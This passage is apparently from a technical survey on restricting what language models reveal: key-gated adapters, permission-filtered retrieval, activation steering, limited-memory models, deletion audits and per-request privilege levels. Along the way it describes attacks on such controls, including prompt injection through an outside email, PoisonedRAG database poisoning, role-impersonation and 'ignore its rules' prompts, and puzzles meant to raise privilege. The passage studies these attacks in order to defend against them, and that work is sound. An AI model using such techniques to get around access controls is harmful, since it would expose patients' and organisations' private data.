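LOCKET, introduced in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026), combines a key in the prompt with separate adapters. A "revealing" adapter learns from private text, and a "defended" adapter learns from the same text with personal details masked. An authorised user's prompt begins with a secret 20-character key, which the model processes as a single unit. A small trained network, the router, uses the model's internal state at that position to choose one adapter. The system then removes the key and runs the prompt again with the chosen adapter attached, so the model can't repeat the key in its answer.

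The router is harder to fool than a model that reads a role. In these language models, the state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so nothing a user writes after the first position can affect the router's choice. Shaaban and Elmahallawy checked this with 3,922 prompts, including jailbreaks and misplaced keys, and then tried all 128,259 entries of the model's vocabulary in the first position. Only the real key selected the revealing adapter. However, a lookup table from keys to adapters would make the same choice without training, so it isn't obvious what the router adds.

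They measured leakage by giving an attacker a passage with a name missing and 50 candidates, so random guessing would succeed 2% of the time. On court judgments, an attacker against Qwen3-8B picked the right name 52.6% of the time with the key and 7.5% without it. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 29.4% and 11.8%. In another test, the attacker generated text and searched it for personal details. With the key, the attacker found 3 details in 500 attempts and 46 in 15,000, but never more than 3 without it. For authorised users, prediction quality was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning on the private text.

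In another test, close to the hospital's case, Shaaban and Elmahallawy gave Llama-3.2-1B three revealing adapters, each with its own key, and one defended adapter. The table shows the attacker's success rate.

| Names from | Court key | Review key | Email key | Wrong or no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 29.4% | 7.7% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Customer reviews | 6.7% | 28.9% | 6.9% | 5.1% |
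| Company emails | 8.0% | 3.9% | 40.6% | 6.1% |

A key for one collection therefore gave little or no advantage on the others. The remaining success without the right key probably comes from clues in the passages, from the base model, and from whatever the masking missed. Shaaban and Elmahallawy acknowledge that LOCKET "controls which adapter answers a request but not what that adapter has learned". The defended adapter was still trained on the private documents, and an attacker without a key could tell somewhat better than chance whether a document had been in the training data (a score of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance). Training the defended adapter with added noise, a technique called differential privacy, lowered the score to 0.50.

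A stolen key, like a stolen password, works until the organisation replaces it. Someone who copies the adapter files can use them without a key.

### What the base model already knows

Separate adapters protect only knowledge that the base model lacks. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing a model's weights by permission is impractical, because restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate cleanly from general ability. This objection is strong against dividing a model that has already been trained, but much weaker against an adapter trained on a hospital's unpublished records, because those records were never in the rest of the model.

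In Jayaraman and colleagues' WMDP experiment, withholding the biology adapter leaves most of the biology knowledge available, because Llama-3.1-8B answers nearly two thirds of WMDP's biology questions correctly with no adapter. To withhold virology itself, a developer would have to filter it out of the base model's training data first, as in Roland and colleagues' LoRA branches.

Attaching every adapter a user is cleared for can also give the model more knowledge than the task needs. If the auditor asks the assistant to summarise an email from outside the hospital, the email could contain hidden instructions to include patients' details in the reply. If the clinic adapter is attached because the auditor is cleared to use it, the model could follow those instructions. Under least privilege, the system should attach only the adapters that the task needs, out of those the user may have. Summarising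 an outside email needs no adapters, and neither does the appointment assistant on the public website.

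## Keeping facts in a database and controlling retrieval

A model can use facts that aren't in its weights if it reads them when it needs them. The hospital could keep its clinic letters, billing records and staff files in a database instead of training adapters on them. It could then change a person's access by editing a permission, or delete a letter, without retraining anything.

How much retrieval permissions protect depends on what the model has already stored in its weights. In ordinary retrieval, a normally pretrained model also receives passages from a database. Permissions control which passages it receives for each user, but everything it learned in pretraining stays available to everyone. A limited-memory language model learns during pretraining to look facts up instead of storing them, so permissions on its database could cover most of the facts it uses. Companies can add ordinary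 retrieval to almost any model, but the published limited-memory models are all small.

### Filtering by permission before the search

Retrieval usually works by comparing vectors, as *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes. A program splits the documents into short passages and stores a vector representing the meaning of each one. It then turns the user's question into a vector and finds the passages with the most similar vectors.

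The search is the best place for a permission check, because a model can't reveal a passage that it never received. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) compares several ways to add this check. The simplest is to search the whole collection and then discard the passages that the user isn't allowed to read. This needs only one index but can leave the user with too few results. If a clerk is allowed to read 1% of the hospital's passages, spread evenly over all subjects, the program would have to fetch about a thousand to find ten the clerk can read.

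The hospital could instead keep a separate index for each role, so that a search never touches a forbidden passage. But if thirty roles share a passage, the hospital has to store it thirty times. A system called HoneyBee divides the data to balance storage against speed.

All these designs apply fixed rules. Some developers instead train a model to judge whether a user's role allows access to a passage, but this can work less well. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of retrieval defences, cites a learned filter called ARBITER that reached an F1 score of 0.89 on 389 queries, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple static filter. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) The recall of some company confidentiality filters fell to 74% when users' questions didn't name the project they were about. Fixed rules, however, depend on correct labels. The survey mentions defences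 that remained vulnerable when researchers corrupted 5% to 10% of the document labels.

Checking permissions only for whole documents can be too coarse, because a single clinic letter may contain a diagnosis, a home address and a staff member's phone number. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes systems that check permissions again after the search. They remove names, trade secrets and other details that the user isn't allowed to see before passing the text to the model.

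A permission filter doesn't block a dangerous passage that the user is allowed to read. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 papers on attacks and found that 42 of them describe attacks that begin by planting material in the database. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers concentrate on protecting the database at that stage. In the PoisonedRAG attack, five planted passages per question made the system give the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time on a standard set of questions. If an outsider got such text onto a page that every patient may read, it would pass the hospital's permission check.

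### Enforcing permissions after the model has read a document

Some researchers let the model read restricted text and try to control how it uses it. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions about the same records with and without a system prompt stating the user's permissions. The prompt changed the models' activations mostly along a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation.

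PERMIT changes activations only within a small set of learned directions like these. A matrix R projects an activation h onto them, giving a short vector z = Rh. For each permission level k, the developer trains a small matrix W_k and a vector b_k, and the model then continues from

h′ = h + αRᵀ(W_k z + b_k − z)

The number α sets the strength of the change. Values around 0.5 worked best, and stronger changes suppressed permitted information as well.

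Sun and colleagues tested this on about 16,000 hospital documents, with four staff roles and four permission levels for each role. Leakage is the share of replies that disclosed information above the user's permission level, and F1 measures how accurately the replies gave the permitted facts. ControlNet is an earlier method that also works on activations.

| | Leakage, Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Leakage, Qwen2.5-7B (%) | F1, Llama-3.1-8B | F1, Qwen2.5-7B |
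|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 96.8 | 97.0 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0 | 42.2 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| ControlNet | 1.0 | 17.7 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| PERMIT | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

When attackers told the Llama model to ignore its rules or to treat them as administrators, leakage rose to 14.0% with rules in the prompt but to only 1.0% with PERMIT.

These are good results for a method that adds less than 0.002% to the model's parameters. But each permission level in this test was a list of fields the user could see. A hospital with records like these could delete the forbidden fields before the model read them, and no prompt could then extract them. PERMIT would be more useful where permitted and forbidden information are hard to separate in the text, a case the test didn't cover. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend adding PERMIT to existing access control.

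*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a related method that needs no training. The developer runs sample questions for each permission p and averages the resulting activations to get an anchor c_p. When a user asks something, the system measures how far the activation h is from the anchor for that user's permission. It lets the model answer if the distance is small and refuses if it is large. In between, it adds

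α(c_p − h) − β Σ_j (c_j − h)

which pulls the activation towards the user's own anchor and pushes it away from the anchors c_j of permissions that the user lacks.

The test used 11,000 invented questions about five company departments. On ordinary questions, the rate of violations, meaning restricted terms in replies, was 1.8% to 3.3% when the prompt stated the rules. The method lowered this to between 0.5% and 0.9%. It made a bigger difference against users who pretended to have another role. Their prompts succeeded about 90% of the time with no rules, about 29% with rules in the prompt, and about 9% with the method. Replies took 10% to 25% longer with the method than with no rules.

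A 9% success rate is still too high for access control, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. The test also covered only single questions, but a real user could collect restricted details over a long conversation. Xu and colleagues add that researchers rarely test retrieval defences against attackers who know how the defence works.

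### Teaching a model to look facts up

Filtering and steering leave what the model learned in pretraining unchanged. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep specific facts from entering the weights. (They changed "Large" to "Limited" in the title of the 2026 version.) In their example, a model should learn that people have mothers and birthplaces, because this helps it with many texts, but it doesn't need to memorise the date and town of Napoleon's birth.

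The method has three steps:

1. **Annotating the training text.** GPT-4o marked the facts in a small set of documents, writing each as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769. One fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B helped to remove poor annotations. A second copy learned from the cleaned set and annotated about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts and a version of the text with a lookup before each fact.
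2. **Pretraining.** A new model learned to predict the annotated text, except for the values that the lookups returned.
3. **Generating text.** When the finished model needs a fact, it writes a marker, an entity and a relation. A program finds the most similar entry in the database and inserts its value into the text, or the word "unknown" if no entry is similar enough. The model then continues writing.

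The second step uses the loss

L(θ) = −Σ_{t∉V} log p_θ(x_t | x_<t)

where x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is everything before it, and V is the set of positions that hold returned values (plus the marker that closes each lookup). Napoleon's date of birth also appears in the original sentence, just after the lookup, and the loss does count that second copy. But the model can copy the date from the lookup, so it gains little by memorising it. Training instead rewards the model for knowing when to look something up and what to ask for.

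Zhao and colleagues trained models with 124 to 382 million parameters. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, removed the need to fit every fact into an entity, a relation and a value. Their annotators mark any stretch of text that states a fact and write a question that it answers. The model's query is an activation instead of words. When the model writes the marker for a fact, the system takes the activation f at that point and searches for the nearest stored vector. To make this work, training adds a second loss that brings f close to the vector q for the matching question and away from the vectors q_k for other questions:

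−log [exp(f·q/τ) / Σ_k exp(f·q_k/τ)]

Here τ is a constant, and the sum covers all the questions in the batch. The complete loss also includes the same comparison in the other direction, from questions to facts.

This lets the database cover much more text. It held about 240 million entries for Wikipedia and 2.2 billion with a large collection of web pages added. Each entry is readable and linked to its source document, so a hospital could in principle give the entry the same permissions as the document. An auditor could read what the model retrieved but not its query, whereas Zhao and colleagues' models write their queries in words that an auditor could read.

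### Scores with and without the database

Both teams compared their models with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text, and then switched the database off. In the table, FactScore is the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. T-REx tests how well the model completes short factual statements, and TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions. The Co-LMLM figures are for the version trained on web pages.

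| Score (%) | Zhao and colleagues, 382 million parameters: FactScore | T-REx | Feldman and colleagues, 360 million parameters: FactScore | T-REx | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database on | 31.9 | 58.1 | 33.3 | 54.5 | 36.9 |
| Database off | 12.8 | 38.5 | 16.2 | 33.3 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary model | 14.0 | 52.0 | 11.9 | 50.5 | 18.6 |

With the database on, these small models can compete with much larger ones. The ordinary Llama-2-7B, which has about 18 times as many parameters as Zhao and colleagues' model, has a FactScore of 34.0%. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Co-LMLM scored 21.7%, similar to GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. SimpleQA is meant to measure what a model remembers, but Co-LMLM could use its database, so the comparison mainly shows how much the database helps.

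For access control, the most useful comparison is between the last two rows, which shows how much less a restricted user could get from these weights than from ordinary ones. On trivia, the model without its database scored half as high as the ordinary model. On T-REx, it kept about two thirds to three quarters of the ordinary score. Some of those answers may be guesses, since the test gives credit if the right word is among the first five, and a profession or nationality is often easy to guess. Zhao and colleagues accept that some factual knowledge stays in the weights.

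The FactScore figures don't show a clear reduction, and Co-LMLM without its database even scored higher than the ordinary model. Ordinary models of this size remember so few facts about people that there is little to remove. Nobody knows how large the difference would be in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Most of Co-LMLM's errors on questions about little-known subjects came from retrieving the wrong database entry. It also sometimes failed to look anything up, and forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points.

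Ordinary retrieval is still better for some material. When Zhao and colleagues gave four Wikipedia passages to an ordinary model with 355 million parameters, it completed 76% of the T-REx statements, compared with 59% for a limited-memory model of the same size, although its FactScore was lower (20% against 24%). Zhao and colleagues consider ordinary retrieval better suited to long or unstructured text, which would include the hospital's clinic letters, and note that a developer can combine it with a limited-memory model. *KARLA* (2026) describes a related design for organisations that already have a structured database and want a model to answer from it.

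### Unlearning by deleting entries

An operator can make a limited-memory model forget a fact by deleting its entry from the database. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the TOFU benchmark by deleting the facts about 5% of its invented authors. The model's answers about those authors then showed no statistically significant difference from those of a model that had never trained on them. Its performance on everything else stayed the same, whereas negative preference optimisation made the model worse in general. Feldman and colleagues got the same result with Co-LMLM.

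For this test, though, Zhao and colleagues started with the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct instead of pretraining a model from scratch. They taught it to use lookups and fine-tuned it on TOFU's fictional authors, with the values left out of the loss. The result shows that a model can learn to use new facts without storing them, but like other results on TOFU, it is weak evidence about knowledge from pretraining.

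### An audit of deletion

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, point out that a single score can't explain why a model still answers correctly after a deletion. The fact might be in the weights, or the search might have found it somewhere else. They used Zhao and colleagues' published model with 382 million parameters, and asked about each fact under three conditions:

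- **Full:** the database is complete and the model can search it.
- **Deletion, search on:** they have deleted the fact, along with any entry that states it under another name, but the model can still search the rest.
- **Deletion, search off:** they have deleted the fact and the model can't search at all.

If the model still answers correctly after an entry is deleted and the search is turned off, the answer counts as leakage from the weights. If it is right only with the search on, the answer came from another entry. The audit covered 12,228 such deletions across thirteen databases and six ways of phrasing the question.

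Leakage from the weights was only 0.11%. The residue, which is the share of deleted facts the model still got right with search on, was larger and depended on the database.

| Database | Correct before deletion (%) | Residue after deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Published database, from Wikipedia | 46 | 0.7 |
| One entry for each fact | 33 | 3.7 |
| Facts stored under other names | 33 | 6.2 |
| Similar entries with different values added | 46 | 7.2 |
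| Differently worded entries with the same value added | 33 | 13.6 |

Raeesi and Roed built the last four types themselves, using small databases about countries, politicians and sports. In one case they deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but another entry still gave the city as the seat of the US government. The search returned that entry, and the model gave the deleted answer.

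The search settings made this more likely because the program returned the nearest entry, instead of "unknown", even when no entry was similar enough to the query. This may explain why there was a residue even with one entry for each fact. The nearest wrong entry can contain the right answer, for example when two politicians belong to the same party, so some of the residue is probably luck. A stricter setting might reduce it, but the audit used only this setting.

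The residue also varied widely around these averages. It is a share of all deleted facts, including those the model got wrong before the deletion. Of the answers that were correct before the deletion, about two fifths survived in the last row. For the country database of that type, the residue was between 23% and 46%, depending on how the question was phrased. The politician database of the same type lowered the average only because the model answered almost nothing correctly, even with every entry in place. Phrasing mattered less in the average over all databases, where the residue was between 6.1% and 9.9%.

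The low leakage figure is encouraging but easy to overstate, because the same model completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements without its database. The audit marked answers more strictly, which probably accounts for part of the gap. In the audit's example of leakage, the model received the word "unknown" when the search was off, which may have discouraged it from guessing. The audit also used only prompts, so Deeb and Roger's retraining test would be a stricter check.

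Raeesi and Roed conclude that the database administrator, more than the model, determines how complete a deletion is. They suggest deleting every entry that is very similar to the target, or storing each fact once and having its other names point to that record.

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Feldman and colleagues tested different permissions for different users, but their findings apply to permissions too, because hiding an entry from a user has the same effect on that user's search as deleting it. If the hospital hides the entry for a doctor's mobile number from patients but also lists that number as the cardiology on-call number, a patient's search might still find it. However, every lookup goes through a program that can check permissions, and a thief who copies only the weights doesn't get the database.

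### Storing skills outside the weights

These methods apply only to facts, though Co-LMLM accepts facts in any wording. Zhao and colleagues' design leaves language skills in the weights, so their models did about as well as ordinary ones on five tests of language understanding, as intended. The researchers describe going beyond simple facts about entities as an unsolved problem.

It isn't clear how a model could look up a skill in the same way. A developer could put exploit code in a database and exclude it from the training loss. The model would retrieve finished programs, but adapting one to a new target takes programming skill, which has to come from training. Without that skill, the model could quote the stored code but not use it well.

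Developers of AI agents store written procedures outside the model, such as the steps of a workflow that worked before. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of this approach, argues that knowledge in the weights is hard to update, combine or govern selectively. People can also inspect a written procedure. But *Learning to Remember* (2026) warns that an agent may save a workflow that worked only because of a shortcut in one test, and recommends checking saved procedures and keeping a way to withdraw them.

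Good procedures help. *SoK* (2026), a review of written skills for agents, cites a benchmark in which carefully chosen procedures raised success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points. Procedures that agents wrote for themselves lowered success rates by 1.3 points. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026), a database of procedures drawn from earlier solutions improved the performance of several reasoning models in mathematics, science and programming.

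In these experiments, the procedures improved already capable models, and nobody removed the underlying skill from the weights. An operator can give a security tester's agent a detailed procedure for finding flaws and withhold it from the appointment assistant. The assistant would be worse at finding flaws than the agent, but it could still use whatever its model learned about programming in pretraining.

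## Setting a model's privilege for each request

An operator could limit how much of a model each request can use without deleting any of the model's knowledge or skills. Rauba and colleagues define privilege as the internal computation that a request can reach while the model replies. Adding their control to an existing model requires some further training, whereas modules that an operator switches on for each user require a new pretraining run.

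The design has three parts. A monitor collects signals about the request, such as its wording or the user's role. An allocator turns those signals into a privilege level g. An enforcer then runs the model with its weights cut down to that level. The allocator should use the least privilege, on average, that still gives good enough replies:

minimise E[g(x)] subject to E[r(x, y)] ≥ u₀

Here x is a request, y is the reply, r scores the reply from 0 to 1, and u₀ is the average score the operator wants.

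This objective avoids waste, but it doesn't account for what a user is entitled to. If the score rewards correct answers, and answering a question about making a virus more transmissible requires full privilege, the highest-scoring allocator may well grant it. An operator who wants to withhold virology knowledge has to build that restriction into the score or set a limit that the allocator can't exceed.

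### One matrix at two settings

The enforcer works on the model's weight matrices. It replaces a matrix W with a product BA that approximates it. (LoRA uses a similar product but adds it to W.) At level g, the model uses only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

W(g) = B_g A_g = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

where b_i is a column of B and a_i is a row of A. The result has the same shape at every level, so the rest of the model needs no changes.

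For example, let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Then W(1) has the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), and W(2) has the rows (2, 2) and (1, 2).

| Input | Output at g = 1 | Output at g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (8, 4) | (8, 5) |
| (1, 3) | (8, 4) | (8, 7) |

The layer can produce any pair of numbers at the higher setting, but at the lower setting it can't distinguish between the two inputs, and every output is a multiple of (2, 1).

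Raising g can make an output unreachable, although Rauba and colleagues say it never does. They argue that outputs at level g are combinations of the first g columns of B, and that outputs at the next level are combinations of those columns and one more. But the next level may not be able to produce every combination of its columns. For example, if the second row of A were also (1, 1), both rows of W(2) would be (2, 2). Every output at g = 2 would then be a multiple of (1, 1), so (8, 4) would be reachable only at g = 1.

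The claim holds if the rows of A are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models* (Rauba and van der Schaar, 2025), which introduced the construction, states this condition. It adds that its training makes exceptions extremely rare, so the omission probably matters little in practice. Even when the rows are independent, the guarantee covers only the outputs of a single layer and doesn't ensure that the whole model gets worse at a task as g falls.

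### Training the lower levels

The developer gets the first version of B and A from singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into parts ordered by size. Simply dropping the smaller parts ruins the model's predictions, because it never learned to work without them. Each training step therefore measures the loss twice, at the highest level m and at a random lower level g:

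L = e^(−s_m) L(m) + s_m + e^(−s_g) L(g) + s_g

Training also adjusts the numbers s. For a given loss, the best value of s is the logarithm of that loss. This gives each level a weight of one divided by its loss, so the lowest levels, which have the largest losses, don't dominate training. Rauba and van der Schaar estimate that a step takes at most about twice as much compute as a step of ordinary training.

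The method was designed to save computation, and in one model it halved the arithmetic while lowering accuracy by five percentage points. This purpose matters for access control because the training optimizes the model's performance at every level, which works against losing any subject that appears in the training text.

### Harder problems take more privilege

Rauba and colleagues tested the idea on three artificial tasks: deciding whether brackets balance, which of two strings is longer, and whether a string contains "aba". They could make each task harder, for instance by nesting the brackets more deeply. Lowering the rank of Pythia-1B's matrices hurt its performance most on the hard bracket problems, while the model could still solve the easy ones.

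They then compared five ways of allocating privilege, with accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. One always used the highest level, another always used the lowest, and a third used the lowest single level that met the target on validation data. The other two started at the lowest level and raised it when the model was uncertain, one step by step and the other by going straight to the highest. The table shows the results for Pythia-1B, averaged over the three targets.

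| Allocation | Brackets: accuracy | Brackets: average rank | Substring: accuracy | Substring: average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always highest | 99% | 2,048 | 100% | 2,048 |
| Always lowest | 87% | 128 | 76% | 128 |
| One level chosen in advance | 91% | 469 | 92% | 597 |
| Raised step by step | 90% | 240 | 89% | 291 |
| Raised by jumping | 90% | 315 | 90% | 859 |

At the 80% target, most methods could stay near the lowest level. The methods differed at 90% and 95%, where a single level high enough for the hard cases was too high for the easy ones. Raising the level step by step roughly halved the average rank but required running the model several times on uncertain cases. On the string-length task, the lowest level already reached 96%, so none of these targets required a higher one.

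These savings are in computation, and hard questions aren't necessarily the dangerous ones. This kind of allocator would give extra privilege to a patient whose message about two overlapping appointments confused the model. It would also give extra privilege for a difficult question about growing a virus, and it might answer an easy question about a poison at the lowest privilege level.

### Withholding chemistry and biology

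To restrict a subject, the operator has to lower the rank in some parts of the model and leave the others alone. Rauba and colleagues converted the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained them on about a billion tokens of general text. They then lowered the rank of one matrix at a time and tested the model on MMLU subjects. Most changes had little effect, but a few clearly lowered the model's scores on particular subjects.

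A search combined the promising changes. Its score rewarded accuracy on the subjects to keep, subtracted twice the accuracy on the subjects to suppress, and heavily penalised any drop of more than one percentage point in a subject to keep. Rauba and colleagues report that the search found settings that suppressed chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, without degrading the other subjects.

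A given rank need not correspond to a given skill, and a skill may be spread over many layers. The method can therefore withhold a subject only to the extent that the model happens to depend on a few places for it. A module trained on virology from the start doesn't rely on chance in this way.

Rauba and colleagues also tested whether a lower rank removes a skill or only hides it, this time with Pythia-1B and the bracket task. When a prompt told the model to refuse and write a poem about the moon, its accuracy fell to near chance. At ranks of 512 and above, a linear probe could still read the right answer from the last layer. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe failed too, which they take as evidence of a real loss of capacity.

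This is reasonable evidence for the bracket task at very low ranks. But the model's ordinary accuracy had also collapsed there, and 64 is half the lowest rank in the allocation tests, where the model still solved 87% of the bracket problems. Balancing brackets is also a computation, so we can infer little from the result about facts in chemistry. Any loss lasts only until somebody raises g again.

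### A stricter test on hazardous knowledge

*Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, and one of its authors was among the original researchers. The team gave each user a fixed profile that sets a level for each of 84 matrices in Qwen3-1.7B. They searched for profiles that would lower the model's scores on the WMDP questions while raising its perplexity on ordinary text by no more than 10%.

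A search like this can select profiles that work well only on the questions used to choose them. Vanagas and colleagues therefore split the questions in half, searched with one half and kept the other for a single final test. On the search half, the three chosen profiles lowered accuracy on their own subjects by 7.5 points in biology, 16.0 in chemistry and 3.4 in cybersecurity. The table shows accuracy on the other half, calculated from the drops they reported.

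| Profile meant to withhold | Biology (%) | Chemistry (%) | Cybersecurity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.1 | 47.8 | 41.6 |
| Biology | 61.3 | 43.3 | 41.4 |
| Chemistry | 61.2 | 42.5 | 40.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 61.3 | 42.9 | 42.6 |

The three profiles had almost the same effect. Each lowered accuracy by about four points in biology and about five in chemistry, and hardly changed it in cybersecurity. A user whose profile withholds biology could still get correct answers to 61% of the biology questions. The biology profile lowered accuracy by 2.9 points in a group of unrelated subjects such as philosophy and law. No cybersecurity profile met the 10% limit, and the one in the table exceeds it slightly.

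Vanagas and colleagues found that the profiles removed knowledge instead of masking it, because a probe's accuracy fell about as much as the model's own. This is a modest success, since the model's accuracy fell so little. On a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the biology profile did somewhat better, lowering accuracy by 6.1 points, but the chemistry profile raised chemistry accuracy by 4.1 points.

Lowering single matrices one at a time raised accuracy in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by as much as 4.3 points. So reducing privilege, in the sense of reachable computation, doesn't always reduce skill.

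To restrict a user's access to several subjects, the provider can combine the subjects' profiles by taking the lowest level for each matrix. This usually strengthened the restrictions, but it could damage skills that each profile had left intact. Suppose the right answer to a history question has a margin of 1.0 over the best wrong answer, and each of two profiles reduces that margin by 0.6. The model still answers correctly under either profile alone, but it answers wrongly if the two reductions add up. On SmolLM2, no single profile changed scores on unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, while all three together lowered them by 17.1. A provider would therefore have to test each combination it wanted to offer.

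There may be theoretical limits too. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024), which Rauba and colleagues cite, studies people who send a service an encoded version of their data, such as a face photo for checking identity. It proves that, if the correct labels are at all uncertain, an encoding that is useful for the task must also reveal something beyond the task's result. The proof is about what an encoding reveals about its input, so it doesn't show that a model's skills are inseparable.

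### Allocation by request and by identity

Rauba and colleagues allow for signals such as the user's role, but the allocators they tested used only the prompt. This is a weakness if privilege is meant to keep something from the person writing the prompt. A patient could get a higher privilege level by adding a confusing puzzle to a question to make the model uncertain. Text hidden in a referral letter might do the same. Anyone who finds the right wording gets the privilege, which recreates the problem of ambient authority.

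In Vanagas and colleagues' design, the provider's server attaches a profile to each user's verified identity, and the user can't change it. The two approaches also work together, if identity sets a ceiling and the request can only lower it:

g = min(g_identity, g_request)

This is a form of attenuation. A clever prompt could raise the second number, but it could never raise the result above the ceiling. As with adapters, the ceiling should also depend on what the task needs.

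Verifying users' identities doesn't stop them from sharing answers. If one user can't get help with biology and another can't get help with chemistry, each can pass questions to the other. Verification also can't make up for a weak restriction, because repeated attempts work against a restricted model that still gives the right answer some of the time. Rauba and colleagues warn that skills suppressed by lower privilege "may be recoverable under adaptive prompting or downstream fine-tuning". The evidence fits this warning better than their argument that repeated prompting eventually defeats a filter but can't recover a suppressed skill.

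### A key for published weights

Someone who has a copy of the weights can set g to its maximum. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap and proposes a secret key that rearranges about 5% of the weights. The published model works normally without the key and gains extra skills when the key is applied. The key is closer to a permission token than a privilege level is, because whoever holds it can use the restricted skills and no prompt can replace it.

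The developer pretrains the model to work in both arrangements, which can take as little as 5% more compute. Further training teaches the model the private material in the keyed arrangement and penalises changes in the public one. A model with 180 million parameters, trained this way on 400 invented biographies, recalled all of them with the key and none without it.

El Feghali and colleagues then fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies and tested it on the other half, much as Deeb and Roger tested unlearned models. It recalled none of the held-out half, even after 100 passes. Applying up to 90% of the key recovered almost nothing.

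These results are much stronger than those for lower ranks, but the models had at most 650 million parameters, and invented biographies may be easier to separate than virology. El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof. They could partly identify the rearranged weights by their size, though not the arrangement, and a more determined attacker might get further. If a key leaked, the developer also couldn't replace it in copies that people had already downloaded.

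## How a restricted skill can return without being stored

At best, a restriction on the weights leaves a model like one that never learned the subject. Even that model can sometimes do what the developer wanted to prevent. A user can put the missing knowledge in the prompt, the model can work it out from related facts, or a tool or another agent can supply it. The harmful use may also depend on the same skill as the model's intended job, so removing the skill would prevent both.

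### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Language models can pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the context window, which researchers call in-context learning. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning is therefore not enough to control what a model does. Its example starts with six basic concepts: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

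Suppose a developer removes tigers from the model completely. The model keeps "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them to reason about cats and zebras. A user can then explain that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the removed material, the user is looking for a prompt such that

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

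Better unlearning wouldn't prevent this. At best, unlearning leaves a model as if it had never seen the material, and the same prompt works on such a model too. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to be imperfect as well, since whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

*UnUnlearning* makes its argument without experiments, and later tests show that the outcome depends on the unlearning method. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) asked two models about invented authors from the TOFU benchmark and put the answer in the prompt. All six unlearning methods made Gemma-2B-IT worse at using that answer, by 15.5% to 100%. After RMU, which scrambles a model's activations, the model replied to one question by repeating the syllable "den".

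Peng and colleagues treat this as a defect, because people may want help with a document that the model was trained to forget, such as their own records. They add a term to the training loss that keeps the unlearned model's answers close to the original's when the prompt contains the fact. Across three unlearning methods, the average score with the fact in the prompt rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B. Scores without the fact in the prompt changed by only two or three percentage points.

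A developer therefore has some control over whether a model can use the knowledge it is given. The hospital might want its staff assistant to read any letter it receives, and its public assistant to fail when given a virology paper. But fine-tuning can undo that kind of protection, as it did in the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance*.

Two other experiments gave seemingly conflicting results on whether examples in the prompt revive unlearned facts. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent lowered a six-billion-parameter model's score from 78.9% to zero, and adding five examples from the forget set to the prompt raised it only to 0.01%. A score of zero may mean that the unlearning had damaged the model too badly for any prompt to help. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reports that facts did return after unlearning with SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimisation.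 When a user reintroduced related facts over several turns, the model's answers matched the forgotten ones slightly better than the original model's did (0.544 against 0.529).

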